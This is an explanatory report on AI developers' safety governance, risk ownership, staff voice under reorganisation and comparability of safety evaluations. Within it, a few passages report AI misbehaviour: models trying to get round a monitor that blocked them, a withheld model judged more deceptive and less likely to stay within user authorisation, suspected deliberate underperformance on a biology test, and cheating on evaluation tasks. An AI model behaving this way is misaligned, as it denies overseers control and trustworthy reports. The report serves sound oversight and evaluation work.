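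xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 came closest to naming risk owners. The company said that it intended to appoint one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. That would make it clear whom to ask about hacking, though a danger that combined hacking with loss of control would still have two owners. And an intention to appoint people is not evidence that the company has done so.

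None of these documents appears to explain what happens to a duty when the company abolishes the post or committee that holds it. They deal better with changes of personnel. OpenAI's framework provides for new appointments to its advisory group, and Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan would replace Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. But the public can't tell whether anyone is now OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. It would help to add a sentence stating that if a post lapses, its duties pass to a named superior until the company reassigns them in writing.

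### What British banks have to write down

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. It applies to a firm's most senior people, whom regulators must approve before they start.

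Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. The firm must also maintain a responsibilities map showing all its senior managers, their reporting lines and how it divides the work among them. In a bank, every activity must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, so a duty that nobody inherited should appear as a gap on the map. Two managers may share a responsibility in limited circumstances, such as a job share, but each then answers for all of it.

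A map of who is responsible for each risk doesn't bring those people's findings together. A large bank normally also has a chief risk officer, whose approved role is to oversee risk across the whole firm. An AI developer with separate owners for biology, hacking and self-improvement risks would need someone in an equivalent role.

A firm must also take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information needed for the job. The same duty applies when an existing manager takes on new responsibilities, so a reorganisation can trigger it even if nobody leaves. According to the conduct regulator's guidance, the material should include judgment and opinion as well as facts and figures, and should identify what needs attention first. For a model tester, that would mean explaining that a score of 58% had nearly led the company to delay a release, not just recording that it was below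 60%.

Under the regime, a regulator can hold a manager liable for a failure in their area only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect from someone in that position. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the bank's regulator fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that a supplier was ready. The bank itself paid £48.65 million in fines. The regime identified an individual with a specific duty, but it did not prevent the failure, and his fine came five years later.

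Evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual conduct, but they were answering their own regulator. The regime also began for all banks at once, so there was no comparable group without it, and other reforms began at the same time. Penalties against senior managers have been rare, which could mean that managers take more care or that cases are hard to prove.

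The paperwork costs money, and in July 2025 the government and regulators proposed cutting the regime's burden by about half. One proposal would let firms submit several changes to a manager's statement together, within six months. That would save work, but a regulator could then have an outdated statement during a busy period of reorganisation such as OpenAI's in 2026.

### What the law requires of AI developers

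The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, somewhat resembles the British approach. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a straightforward way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break those rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

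Signatories to the code must define who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the company. The code describes one arrangement that is presumed to meet this requirement. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk. Executives who run activities such as research are responsible for the risks those activities create, and they assign parts of that responsibility to managers below them. Another executive, who must not also be in charge of research or products, supports and monitors the company's handling of risk. Auditors or other assessors check whether the system works.

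The code thus allows risk owners inside research but pairs them with an executive outside it. A vice president of research and safety could own risks but could not be the independent monitor. OpenAI could still comply by assigning monitoring to someone else or defending a different structure, but the code makes it reasonable to ask who the monitor is.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is less specific about individual responsibility. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how its internal governance ensures that it carries out its safety procedures. The company must follow its framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require it to name an owner for each risk or to pass on information when someone new takes over a post.

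A reorganisation can still trigger disclosure under California's law, which requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. If a company abolishes a post that has a duty under its framework, it will probably have to publish a revision. But if the framework refers only to "our team", the company can give the same duty to different people without telling anyone. This gives developers a reason to name fewer posts. California could remove that incentive by requiring every framework to name a responsible post for each danger it covers, and a successor if the company abolishes that post.

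## Whether staff raise problems after repeated reorganisation

Naming a responsible person for each danger helps only if staff tell that person what they find. Suppose a tester suspects that a new model deliberately did badly on a biology test because it recognised the test. The tester isn't sure, and checking would delay the release. If a reorganisation brought in a new manager last month, that manager doesn't know that the tester is usually right about such things, as a longtime manager might have known. The tester also can't predict how the new manager treats people who bring bad news.

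### Silence from fear and silence from resignation

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that organisations become rigid when threatened. Kleizen's doctoral thesis on public bodies, *Legacies of the past* (2020), applies this threat-rigidity theory to reorganisation. A merger or split threatens people because they may lose their jobs, their standing or a project they value. Managers are anxious too, and feel they must act quickly. They make more decisions alone or with a few trusted colleagues, insist on formal rules and lose patience with dissent. Stress also makes people worse at taking in information, particularly if it contradicts what they already believe. Staff lower down respond by taking fewer risks and making fewer suggestions, so managers learn even less about what is going wrong.

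The evidence for the theory is mixed. Kleizen cites research in which layoffs made staff less willing to take risks or make suggestions, and a study of 980 organisations whose managers became more directive after the financial crisis. But studies of how whole firms respond to threats have produced conflicting results, and some firms change more under pressure. One proposed explanation is that firms experiment while their losses are small and become cautious once they pass a certain point. An AI developer that reorganises its safety teams while its business is growing may not see itself as threatened, but the people in those teams may feel threatened.

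The management scholars Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos pointed out in 2001 that people keep quiet for different reasons. Defensive silence means withholding a concern for fear of what would follow from raising it. Acquiescent silence comes from resignation, the belief that speaking up would change nothing. The tester in the example might expect the new manager to mark them as a troublemaker, or might have reported the same worry to two earlier managers who both moved on before acting. A promise not to punish anyone would help a fearful tester, but a resigned one would need to see somebody act on a report.

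Either kind of silence can be deadly. Kleizen's example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after insulating foam had struck its wing. NASA's engineers had long known that foam could damage a shuttle. But earlier flights had survived such strikes, so managers came to think them harmless, and the engineers grew reluctant to contradict their superiors. Kleizen does not blame a reorganisation for this, but the case shows that silence can be dangerous whatever its cause.

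### What Norwegian civil servants reported

The most direct evidence on reorganisation comes from *Just keep silent…Defensive silence as a reaction to successive structural reforms* (Wynen, Kleizen and colleagues, 2020), which is also a chapter of Kleizen's thesis. It combines surveys of Norwegian state agencies from 2006 and 2016 with a database of structural changes to each agency since its founding. The surveys gave usable answers from 1,077 employees at 41 agencies, and the database recorded 156 changes at those agencies, such as absorbing another unit, losing one, moving under a different parent body or taking a new name.

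Two survey questions measured defensive silence. One asked employees whether, in the past year, they had failed to raise a problem in their area because they expected a dispute. The other asked whether they had put aside proposals, draft laws or regulations because of controversy. Answers ran from 1 (very often) to 5 (never) and averaged about 4.3 on both questions, so most employees said they rarely held back. The researchers combined the answers into an index, averaging 3.9, on which a lower score means more silence. They compared agencies with different histories, allowing for the employee's age, job and attitude to superiors, the agency's age and function, and several other factors.

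They counted past reorganisations in three ways. Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, are in brackets.

| How the researchers counted reorganisations | Change in the index | Change if name changes don't count |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | −0.04 (0.01) | −0.04 (0.01) |
| Older ones somewhat less | −0.03 (0.01) | −0.05 (0.02) |
| Recent ones far more than older ones | −0.18 (0.10) | −0.26 (0.11) |

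On the simplest count, each further reorganisation went with a fall of 0.04 points on the index. The researchers call this a 4% increase in silence, apparently because they read 0.04 as a percentage. But the index is measured in points, and 0.04 is about 1% of 3.9. The 4% figure would be roughly right if the index were on a logarithmic scale.

It is more useful to compare the shift with the ordinary differences between employees than to express it as a percentage, because the index has no natural zero. One reorganisation corresponds to about a twentieth of the index's standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, which is 0.76. This is roughly equivalent to one employee in 25 moving a step towards "very often" on both questions while everyone else stayed the same. Current or past membership of a political party was associated with a difference of 0.18, as much as four or five reorganisations.

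The estimate that gives most weight to recent changes is larger but less certain. A new reorganisation was associated with a fall of 0.18 points, which the researchers call roughly 20%, though it is under 5% of the average. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.38 to a rise of 0.02, so the data are compatible with no effect. The result is firmer when name changes are left out, because the interval then runs from a fall of 0.48 to a fall of 0.04 and excludes zero. This is plausible, since a new name probably worries people less than a merger does.

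The number of reorganisations had almost no correlation with either answer before the researchers adjusted for other factors. There are good reasons to adjust. For example, older agencies had been through more reorganisations, so a raw comparison partly compares old agencies with young ones. But the finding depends on whether they chose the right adjustments.

The researchers acknowledge that the design cannot rule out reverse causation either. An agency whose staff hide problems may perform badly, and ministers may reorganise it for that reason. Controversial work could also produce both patterns, because ministers may interfere more with an agency that does such work, and its staff have more controversial proposals to put aside. Following the same agencies and people through a reorganisation would help to separate these explanations.

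The survey has other problems. Over 3,400 people took part in the two rounds, but fewer than a third answered every question the analysis needed. Those people had similar backgrounds to the rest, but they may not have been equally candid about their own silence. The questions covered avoiding disputes and controversy, which is only part of defensive silence. An official who drops a hopeless proposal to save everyone's time might give the same answer as one who fears for their career. The researchers also had no data on whether managers had centralised control, so threat-rigidity remains a possible but untested explanation.

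Kleizen argues that Norway was an unlikely place to find the effect, because its workplaces have fairly flat hierarchies and tolerate disagreement. If so, the effect may be stronger elsewhere. AI developers also reorganise much more often. The average employee in the study worked at an agency that had been reorganised about three times in about 40 years, whereas OpenAI restructured its safety teams at least eight times in 31 months. Multiplying 0.04 by eight would not give a valid estimate for OpenAI. The estimate that emphasises recent changes is closer to OpenAI's situation, but it is also the least certain.

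Much of the research on repeated reorganisation comes from one group, the GOVTRUST Centre of Excellence at the University of Antwerp. The group has also linked repeated reform to higher absenteeism and less support for innovation. It says that research on the subject is still limited and that little is known about why the harm occurs.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals came about two months after OpenAI had rearranged its safety teams twice, and the two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear at a time of rapid change. Nobody has reported that the dismissals themselves changed a unit, its duties or its reporting line.

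A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They feared that the company's norms were shifting and said that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for behaviour that had been normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

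Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

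Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still check what the models are doing and why. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejected this. It first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and it told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, after the letter appeared, it said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's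 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments. OpenAI did not describe the alleged violations in detail in any of these replies.

Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, and a company whose models are valuable to spies and criminals needs strict rules on information. But outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the three did and which policies they broke. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI developers alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. For colleagues who know little more than the public and can't tell which behaviour led to the dismissals, the cautious response is to avoid anything that might resemble it, including discussions with outside evaluators that the company would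 have approved.

Both sides could be right about the rules, because a policy on confidential information may be clear in ordinary cases but hard to apply to an outside investigator with unusual access. The three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies for it "in real time". They did not mention the summer's restructurings, so their letter is evidence about unclear rules during rapid change, not about the effects of reorganisation.

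Reorganisation can similarly make rules unclear, because staff often rely on a manager's informal approval. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported his work. An employee with only spoken approval is in a weak position if the manager who gave it moves to another job. No public evidence shows that this happened to any of the three. A developer could reduce the risk by recording such approvals and having each new manager confirm or withdraw them in writing.

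The evidence that other staff became afraid is weak because it comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and were describing colleagues they no longer worked with. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI staff had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which is evidence that staff had earlier felt able to speak up, although signing with hundreds of others is much safer than objecting alone. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That fear has so far proved exaggerated, since METR was among the outside assessors OpenAI let in that November, although with less access than it had suggested.

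The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which seems sensible. The Norwegian study appears to point the other way, because the interpretation given in it is that employees were more silent where rules about the job were clearer. That interpretation may be backwards, since the thesis doesn't show which answers received high numbers and which low. On a similar question, about the importance of professional considerations, the average was only 1.4, which would be strange for civil servants if 1 meant "unimportant". If the question about rules also gave low numbers to the stronger answers, employees with clearer rules were less silent.

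### Channels that survive a change of manager

A concern that a tester mentions only to a manager may be lost when that manager leaves. A channel for raising concerns is more durable if it leads to someone outside the tester's reporting line and keeps a record. Kleizen's chapter recommends anonymous reporting, ombudsmen and whistleblower protection. It also recommends that managers make clear they won't punish people for raising sensitive matters.

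California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give staff who work on the most serious safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, which helps those who are afraid to speak up. The developer must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any whom the report accuses. It must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report, which helps staff who doubt that anyone will act. This duty continues if a reorganisation replaces the manager halfway through an investigation.

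Anonymity is hard to preserve in a small team. If only two of a company's biology testers ran a particular test, a detailed complaint about it probably came from one of them. Whoever handles the complaint also needs access to someone who understands it. After a team breaks up, the company's lawyers may receive a report that a test was too easy for the model and have nobody left to ask whether that is true.

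Developers' policies send staff concerns to different parts of the organisation. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's conduct could go to the board. This channel would still work under a new officer, but Anthropic would have to reassign it if it abolished the post. OpenAI's 2025 framework refers staff to a company-wide policy on raising concerns, which depends less on how the safety teams are organised.

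Direct access to a board committee may last longer than access to any manager. Zico Kolter chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee through six of the eight restructurings, so a tester who could contact him could have continued to do so through all six. But people are unlikely to use a route that seems reserved for emergencies. The committee could make contact routine by regularly meeting safety staff without their managers present. This would take directors' time, and managers might resent it, particularly if staff brought minor grievances. The meetings also wouldn't guarantee anyone's job. Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members, and OpenAI still dismissed him.

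Whistleblower law doesn't depend on a company's structure, but it has gaps. SB 53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, provided they have reasonable cause to believe it. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

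SB 53 covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a reorganisation moves a tester to a healthcare product, that person may no longer qualify, even if they know about a danger from their old job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them when reporting suspected lawbreaking, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. SB 53's list of recipients also omits outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher in Korbak's position would have to rely mainly on the company's own policies when talking to them.

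Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act violations made inside a company, to the authorities or, in limited circumstances, to the public. The EU's AI Office also runs an online tool for anonymous reports. It is unclear how much either would help an employee who lost their job in San Francisco.

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals exposed the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and writes as an advocate, but a company has an obvious conflict of interest when it investigates a complaint made against it by one of its own employees.

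The EU's code of practice suggests a way to find out whether staff feel able to use these channels. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is a company whose anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about serious risks and know how to do so. A developer could ask its safety staff the two Norwegian questions before a reorganisation, and again six months and a year later. The answers would be better evidence about that developer than any study of Norwegian agencies. If the team had only twelve people, the developer would have to combine their answers with those of other teams to keep them anonymous, and even then it could not detect a shift as small as the one in Norway.

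## Keeping safety evaluations comparable when teams change

Repeating a dangerous-capability evaluation on a second AI model is harder than repeating a staff survey after a reorganisation, because the questions are only one part of the evaluation.

### What has to stay the same

Two results are comparable if the testers kept seven things fixed, or know how much each change affects the score.

| What must stay fixed | How a new team could change it without noticing |
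|---|---|
| Tasks | It removes questions that look faulty but keeps the test's name |
| Scoring | It upgrades the AI model that grades the answers |
| Prompting and tools | It uses the company's newest scaffold, which lets the model retry failed steps |
| Computing budget | It raises a time limit so that long runs can finish |
| Safeguards on or off | It tests the version that customers will use, which refuses more often |
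| Human baseline | It compares the model with graduate students, where the old team used experienced virologists |
| Threshold | It keeps the old number after changing any of the other six |

Each of these changes could be sensible, so a busy tester may not think it worth recording, but the effects can be large. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four (1 − 0.7⁴). A team that starts counting the best of four attempts would more than double the score even though the model hasn't changed.

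How evaluators score refusals can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. OpenAI also counts refusals and guarded answers as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, which raises the score to 54, or 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological dangers, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. The threshold is 80%, so Astra falls below it by the first method and above it by the other two.

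OpenAI scored models inconsistently in one of its own charts. A note in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that an older model looks weak in the chart only because its bar leaves out the adjustment for refusals. With the adjustment, that model's score rises from 65% to 83.8%.

Evaluation results are also not comparable if one team discards attempts in which the model cheated and its successor counts them as successes. METR (2026) discarded such attempts when it estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, could complete. This left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider it a robust measurement.

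A test's computing budget can depend on how a company classifies the test. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting because most customers use the model that way, and runs capability tests at the highest. If a reorganisation moved a test from one category to the other, the new team might change the setting by following its usual practice.

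### Bridging runs

A developer that has to change a test can measure the effect with a bridging run, in which it tests the same models with both the old and the new method. Suppose the old test scores two models 40 and 60, and the new one scores them 55 and 70. A gap of 20 points has become a gap of 15, so each old point is worth 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 new points. For the weaker model, 0.75 × 40 = 30, which is 25 short of its new score. The conversion is therefore:

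new = 25 + 0.75 × old

An old threshold of 50 becomes 25 + 0.75 × 50 = 62.5 on the new test. If the team kept the threshold at 50, it would flag a model that would have scored only 33 on the old test. If the new test were harder than the old one, keeping the old threshold would let dangerous models through.

Guessing could explain these numbers. If the old test asked for written answers and the new one offers four choices, a model that knows 40% of the answers will guess a quarter of the other 60% correctly and score 55%. A model that knows 60% will score 70%. Knowing why the scores changed is a better reason to trust a conversion than how well the line fits.

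Two models are too few because a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so a bad fit would go unnoticed. A third model that scored 80 on the old test should score 85 on the new one. If it scores 95, the line is wrong or chance has distorted a result. On a test with 100 questions, luck can easily move a middling score by five points. If the two new scores had been 50 and 75, the conversion would be new = 1.25 × old. The threshold of 50 would still become 62.5, because it lies halfway between the models and the errors cancel, but a threshold of 80 would become 100 instead of 85. A bridging run therefore needs several models, with some on each side of the threshold.

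Testing more models won't improve the conversion between old and new scores if the old test is saturated, meaning that all the models score close to the maximum. The conversion also fails if the tests measure different skills, or if the relationship between the scores differs between kinds of model. For example, a model that refuses often may lose 20 points when a new team switches safeguards on, while a more compliant one loses two, so no single conversion line can correct both scores.

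### The fall in American reading scores in 1986

The 1986 results of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme that tests samples of students, suggested that 9- and 17-year-olds read much worse than in 1984. NAEP had to work out whether the fall was real. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a slight improvement among 13-year-olds, which made the falls at the other two ages harder to explain. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the programme had apparently seen no such result in its 18-year history, and the investigation delayed publication by at least four months.

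The Educational Testing Service took over the programme in 1983 and ran both the 1984 and 1986 assessments, so the change of contractor alone can't explain the fall in scores. But its procedures changed between the two assessments. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of eligible ages, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and coverage of four subjects. Reading questions therefore appeared in different booklets, next to questions on different subjects. The new dates can't explain the fall among 17-year-olds, who were already tested in spring before the change.

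A panel of experts blamed the decline on changes in the test's design and administration, which it thought might have hurt weaker readers most. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the decline was real. Officials published the 1986 results without comparing them with earlier years. They also agreed to use the 1988 assessment to check whether the decline was real (Education Week, 1990).

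The 1988 study, led by Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, was a bridging run that tested students instead of models. One random sample took the test with the 1984 booklets and procedures, and an equivalent sample took it with those of 1986. Because both samples took it in the same year, any difference between their results beyond chance had to come from the test. Comparing the 1988 students who took the 1984 version with the students of 1984 then showed how much reading ability had changed.

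In an invented example, students average 290 in 1984 and 279 in 1986, after the test is changed. In 1988, one sample of students takes the old version and averages 290, while another takes the changed version and averages 282. The change to the test lowers scores by 8 points, which explains 8 of the 11 points lost in 1986. The other 3 could be a real but temporary decline, or chance.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) found that changes in the test accounted for much of the apparent fall in scores. On the old version, average scores in 1988 were within about a point of those in 1984 at all three ages. Beaton concluded that a test used to measure change should be kept the same.

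The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) now runs two kinds of assessment. A long-term trend test keeps its content and procedures as constant as possible, while the main assessment can change as schools do. When officials modernised the trend test in 2004, they gave the old and new versions to separate random samples of students. An AI developer can't copy this method exactly because it has a handful of very different models instead of thousands of randomly chosen students.

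### OpenAI's tests before and after July 2026

OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 report on 9 July 2026, as it began merging its safety teams with research, so most of the testing for that report came before the summer's changes. It published its Astra report on 3 September, after the disputed change to Preparedness. Astra is much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI tested both for the same three kinds of danger.

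| Test | Change by September | Reason given with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions instead of 350 | None |
| Three other tests for the High level in biology | No apparent change | – |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | 1,100 sequences to predict instead of 1,000; the model's computer no longer has a graphics processor | None |
| Protein binding and DNA design | Retired after a final run; three new tests | Faults in both tests |
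| Two hacking tests for the High level | Retired | Saturated |
| VulnLMP, a search for flaws in real software | Retired | Other tests and expert-led trials replace it |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | A full break-in now earns full marks | Matches the public leaderboard |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | Always offline; no time limit | Less cheating and a lower risk of escape; none for the time limit |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding software flaws) | New grading method | The old grader could not reliably trace a flaw to its cause |
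| Five self-improvement tests | Same suite | – |

OpenAI explained most of the changes, and some of its explanations are very specific. In the protein test, the model had to find the one protein in five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some intermediate versions of Astra inferred this because the name of a setting included "single_true". Someone who took over the test could use that explanation to avoid the same mistake.

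The unexplained changes are small but still matter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on the 350 virology questions and Astra 55.8% on the 322, before adjusting for refusals. Astra's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 51% to 59%, depending on how many of the 28 missing questions it got right, so the 0.3-point difference does not show which model is better. The virus-shell scores, 0.529 for Sol and 0.528 for Astra, are also hard to compare. OpenAI printed the same figure for Sol in September as in July, so it may have compared Astra with a result from the older set-up.

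OpenAI warns in both reports that earlier scores are generally not comparable with new ones. Its main remedy is to retest older models and print their new scores beside the latest model's. Results from Irregular, an outside company that tests models for hacking ability, show why retesting matters. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of the 197 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test (10%). In September, the same model solved 34 of 226 (15%). Astra solved 86 of 226 (38%), about four times Sol's July rate but only two and a half times its September rate.

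Retesting an old model lets evaluators compare it with a new one, but doesn't convert an old test's threshold into one for a new test. OpenAI's biology tests come close to a bridging run, because Sol and Astra have scores on both the retired and the new ones. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0% on the retired protein-binding test, while Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40 on a new test of protein function. A line through the two models' scores slopes downwards and would convert the old threshold of 30% into about 0.005 on the new test, which nearly any useful model would pass. The tests evidently measure different things. OpenAI sensibly set a new threshold of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called it preliminary.

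OpenAI retired VulnLMP after using it in July as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level for hacking. In September it rated Astra Critical based on different tests, including trials in which Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system under expert supervision. The change in tests alone is unlikely to explain the higher rating, because Astra also did far better than Sol when both took the same tests. In one, the models had to attack software similar to OpenAI's internal systems, and Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets while Sol succeeded against one.

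OpenAI also retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, saying that recent models had saturated them. That explanation fits the first test better than the second, because in July GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted every attack on the first but only 91% of those on the second.

The reports do not show that reorganisation caused any of these changes. OpenAI had replaced its self-improvement tests in the July report because one old test was becoming saturated and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test's conditions. It had also begun replacing the two biology tests before it tested Astra. Models were improving so quickly that a stable team would probably have retired some tests too. New staff could have made the unexplained changes, or experienced testers could have corrected faulty questions without saying so.

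### Anthropic's tests and changes to the frameworks

Anthropic's tests also changed, although there is no public record of its safety teams being restructured as OpenAI's were. In May 2025, it relied heavily on automated tests to judge whether Claude Opus 4 could do the work of an AI researcher. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the model had saturated most of those tests, so they could no longer rule out that it had reached the next capability threshold. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

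Both reports came out before July 2026, so they show only that tests change even without a known reorganisation. The survey also makes evaluations harder to compare in a new way, because its result depends on which employees answer. If Anthropic moved those 16 people to other work and surveyed their successors, a different result might reflect the change in people rather than a change in the model.

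The frameworks themselves can also break a series of results.

| Framework | Date of revision | Change in tracked risks or thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion; replaced model autonomy with AI self-improvement; cut four risk levels to two |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | March 2025 | Added a higher threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; split the one for AI research in two |
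| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | September 2025 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to halt training whenever safeguards were not ready |

OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion in 2024. Its 2025 framework revision removed both that category and that level, so nobody could track the rating across later models. Google DeepMind began tracking a closely related danger five months later, which suggests that experts disagreed about its importance. OpenAI's written definitions of High and Critical then stayed the same into late 2026, but the tests and scores it used to apply them changed, and the framework does not show those changes.

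### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the next month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether a model stays within what the user authorised and whether it truthfully reports what it did.

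This is good evidence that OpenAI could still test its models and act on bad results despite the summer's restructurings. So is the company's decision to slow the original Astra in August, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The September decision is more relevant to comparability, because staff could only tell that a model had become worse by comparing it with the previous one.

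OpenAI had been updating tests of this kind that same month. On 22 September it added results from "slightly updated versions" of five alignment tests, which check whether a model respects restrictions and is honest with users. One tests whether a model tries to get round a monitoring system that has blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one. If staff had compared a new model's score on the updated test with an old model's score on the original, they might have mistaken the effect of changing the test for a decline in alignment. OpenAI avoided this by running the original Astra on the new versions too. It has not said whether these were the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

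Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Comparable tests matter to that argument because a regulator or outside evaluator could check such a decision only by repeating the tests on both models. One cancelled release also can't show that OpenAI would notice a smaller decline, or a decline in a skill it had stopped testing.

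### Making old results usable by a new team

A developer could keep a small set of reference tests with fixed questions and procedures, and run them on every major model. It should also keep at least one old model and retest it whenever the team or the method changes. The old model stays the same, so if its score moves by more than chance allows, the procedure must have changed. Retesting would reveal a new grader or a longer time limit even if nobody had recorded the change.

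Frozen tests become less informative over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, and OpenAI suspects the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to break in. Developers therefore also need newer tests, and should start a bridging run before the old test saturates.

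Versioned procedures would record all seven conditions for every result, along with the software and settings. If staff changed any of them, the test would get a new version number, and scores from different versions would not appear on the same chart without a warning. Versioning also makes mistakes easier to trace. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them because staff had configured the test wrongly. Versioning adds little work, since software can log most settings automatically, but somebody has to decide when a small correction needs a new version number.

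A log of reasons would contain a sentence or two explaining each change. For the virology test, the entry would include the reason 28 questions were removed and the old models' scores on the remaining questions. Publishing some reasons would give attackers information they need, but a developer could keep the full entry private and publish only the number of questions removed and a general explanation.

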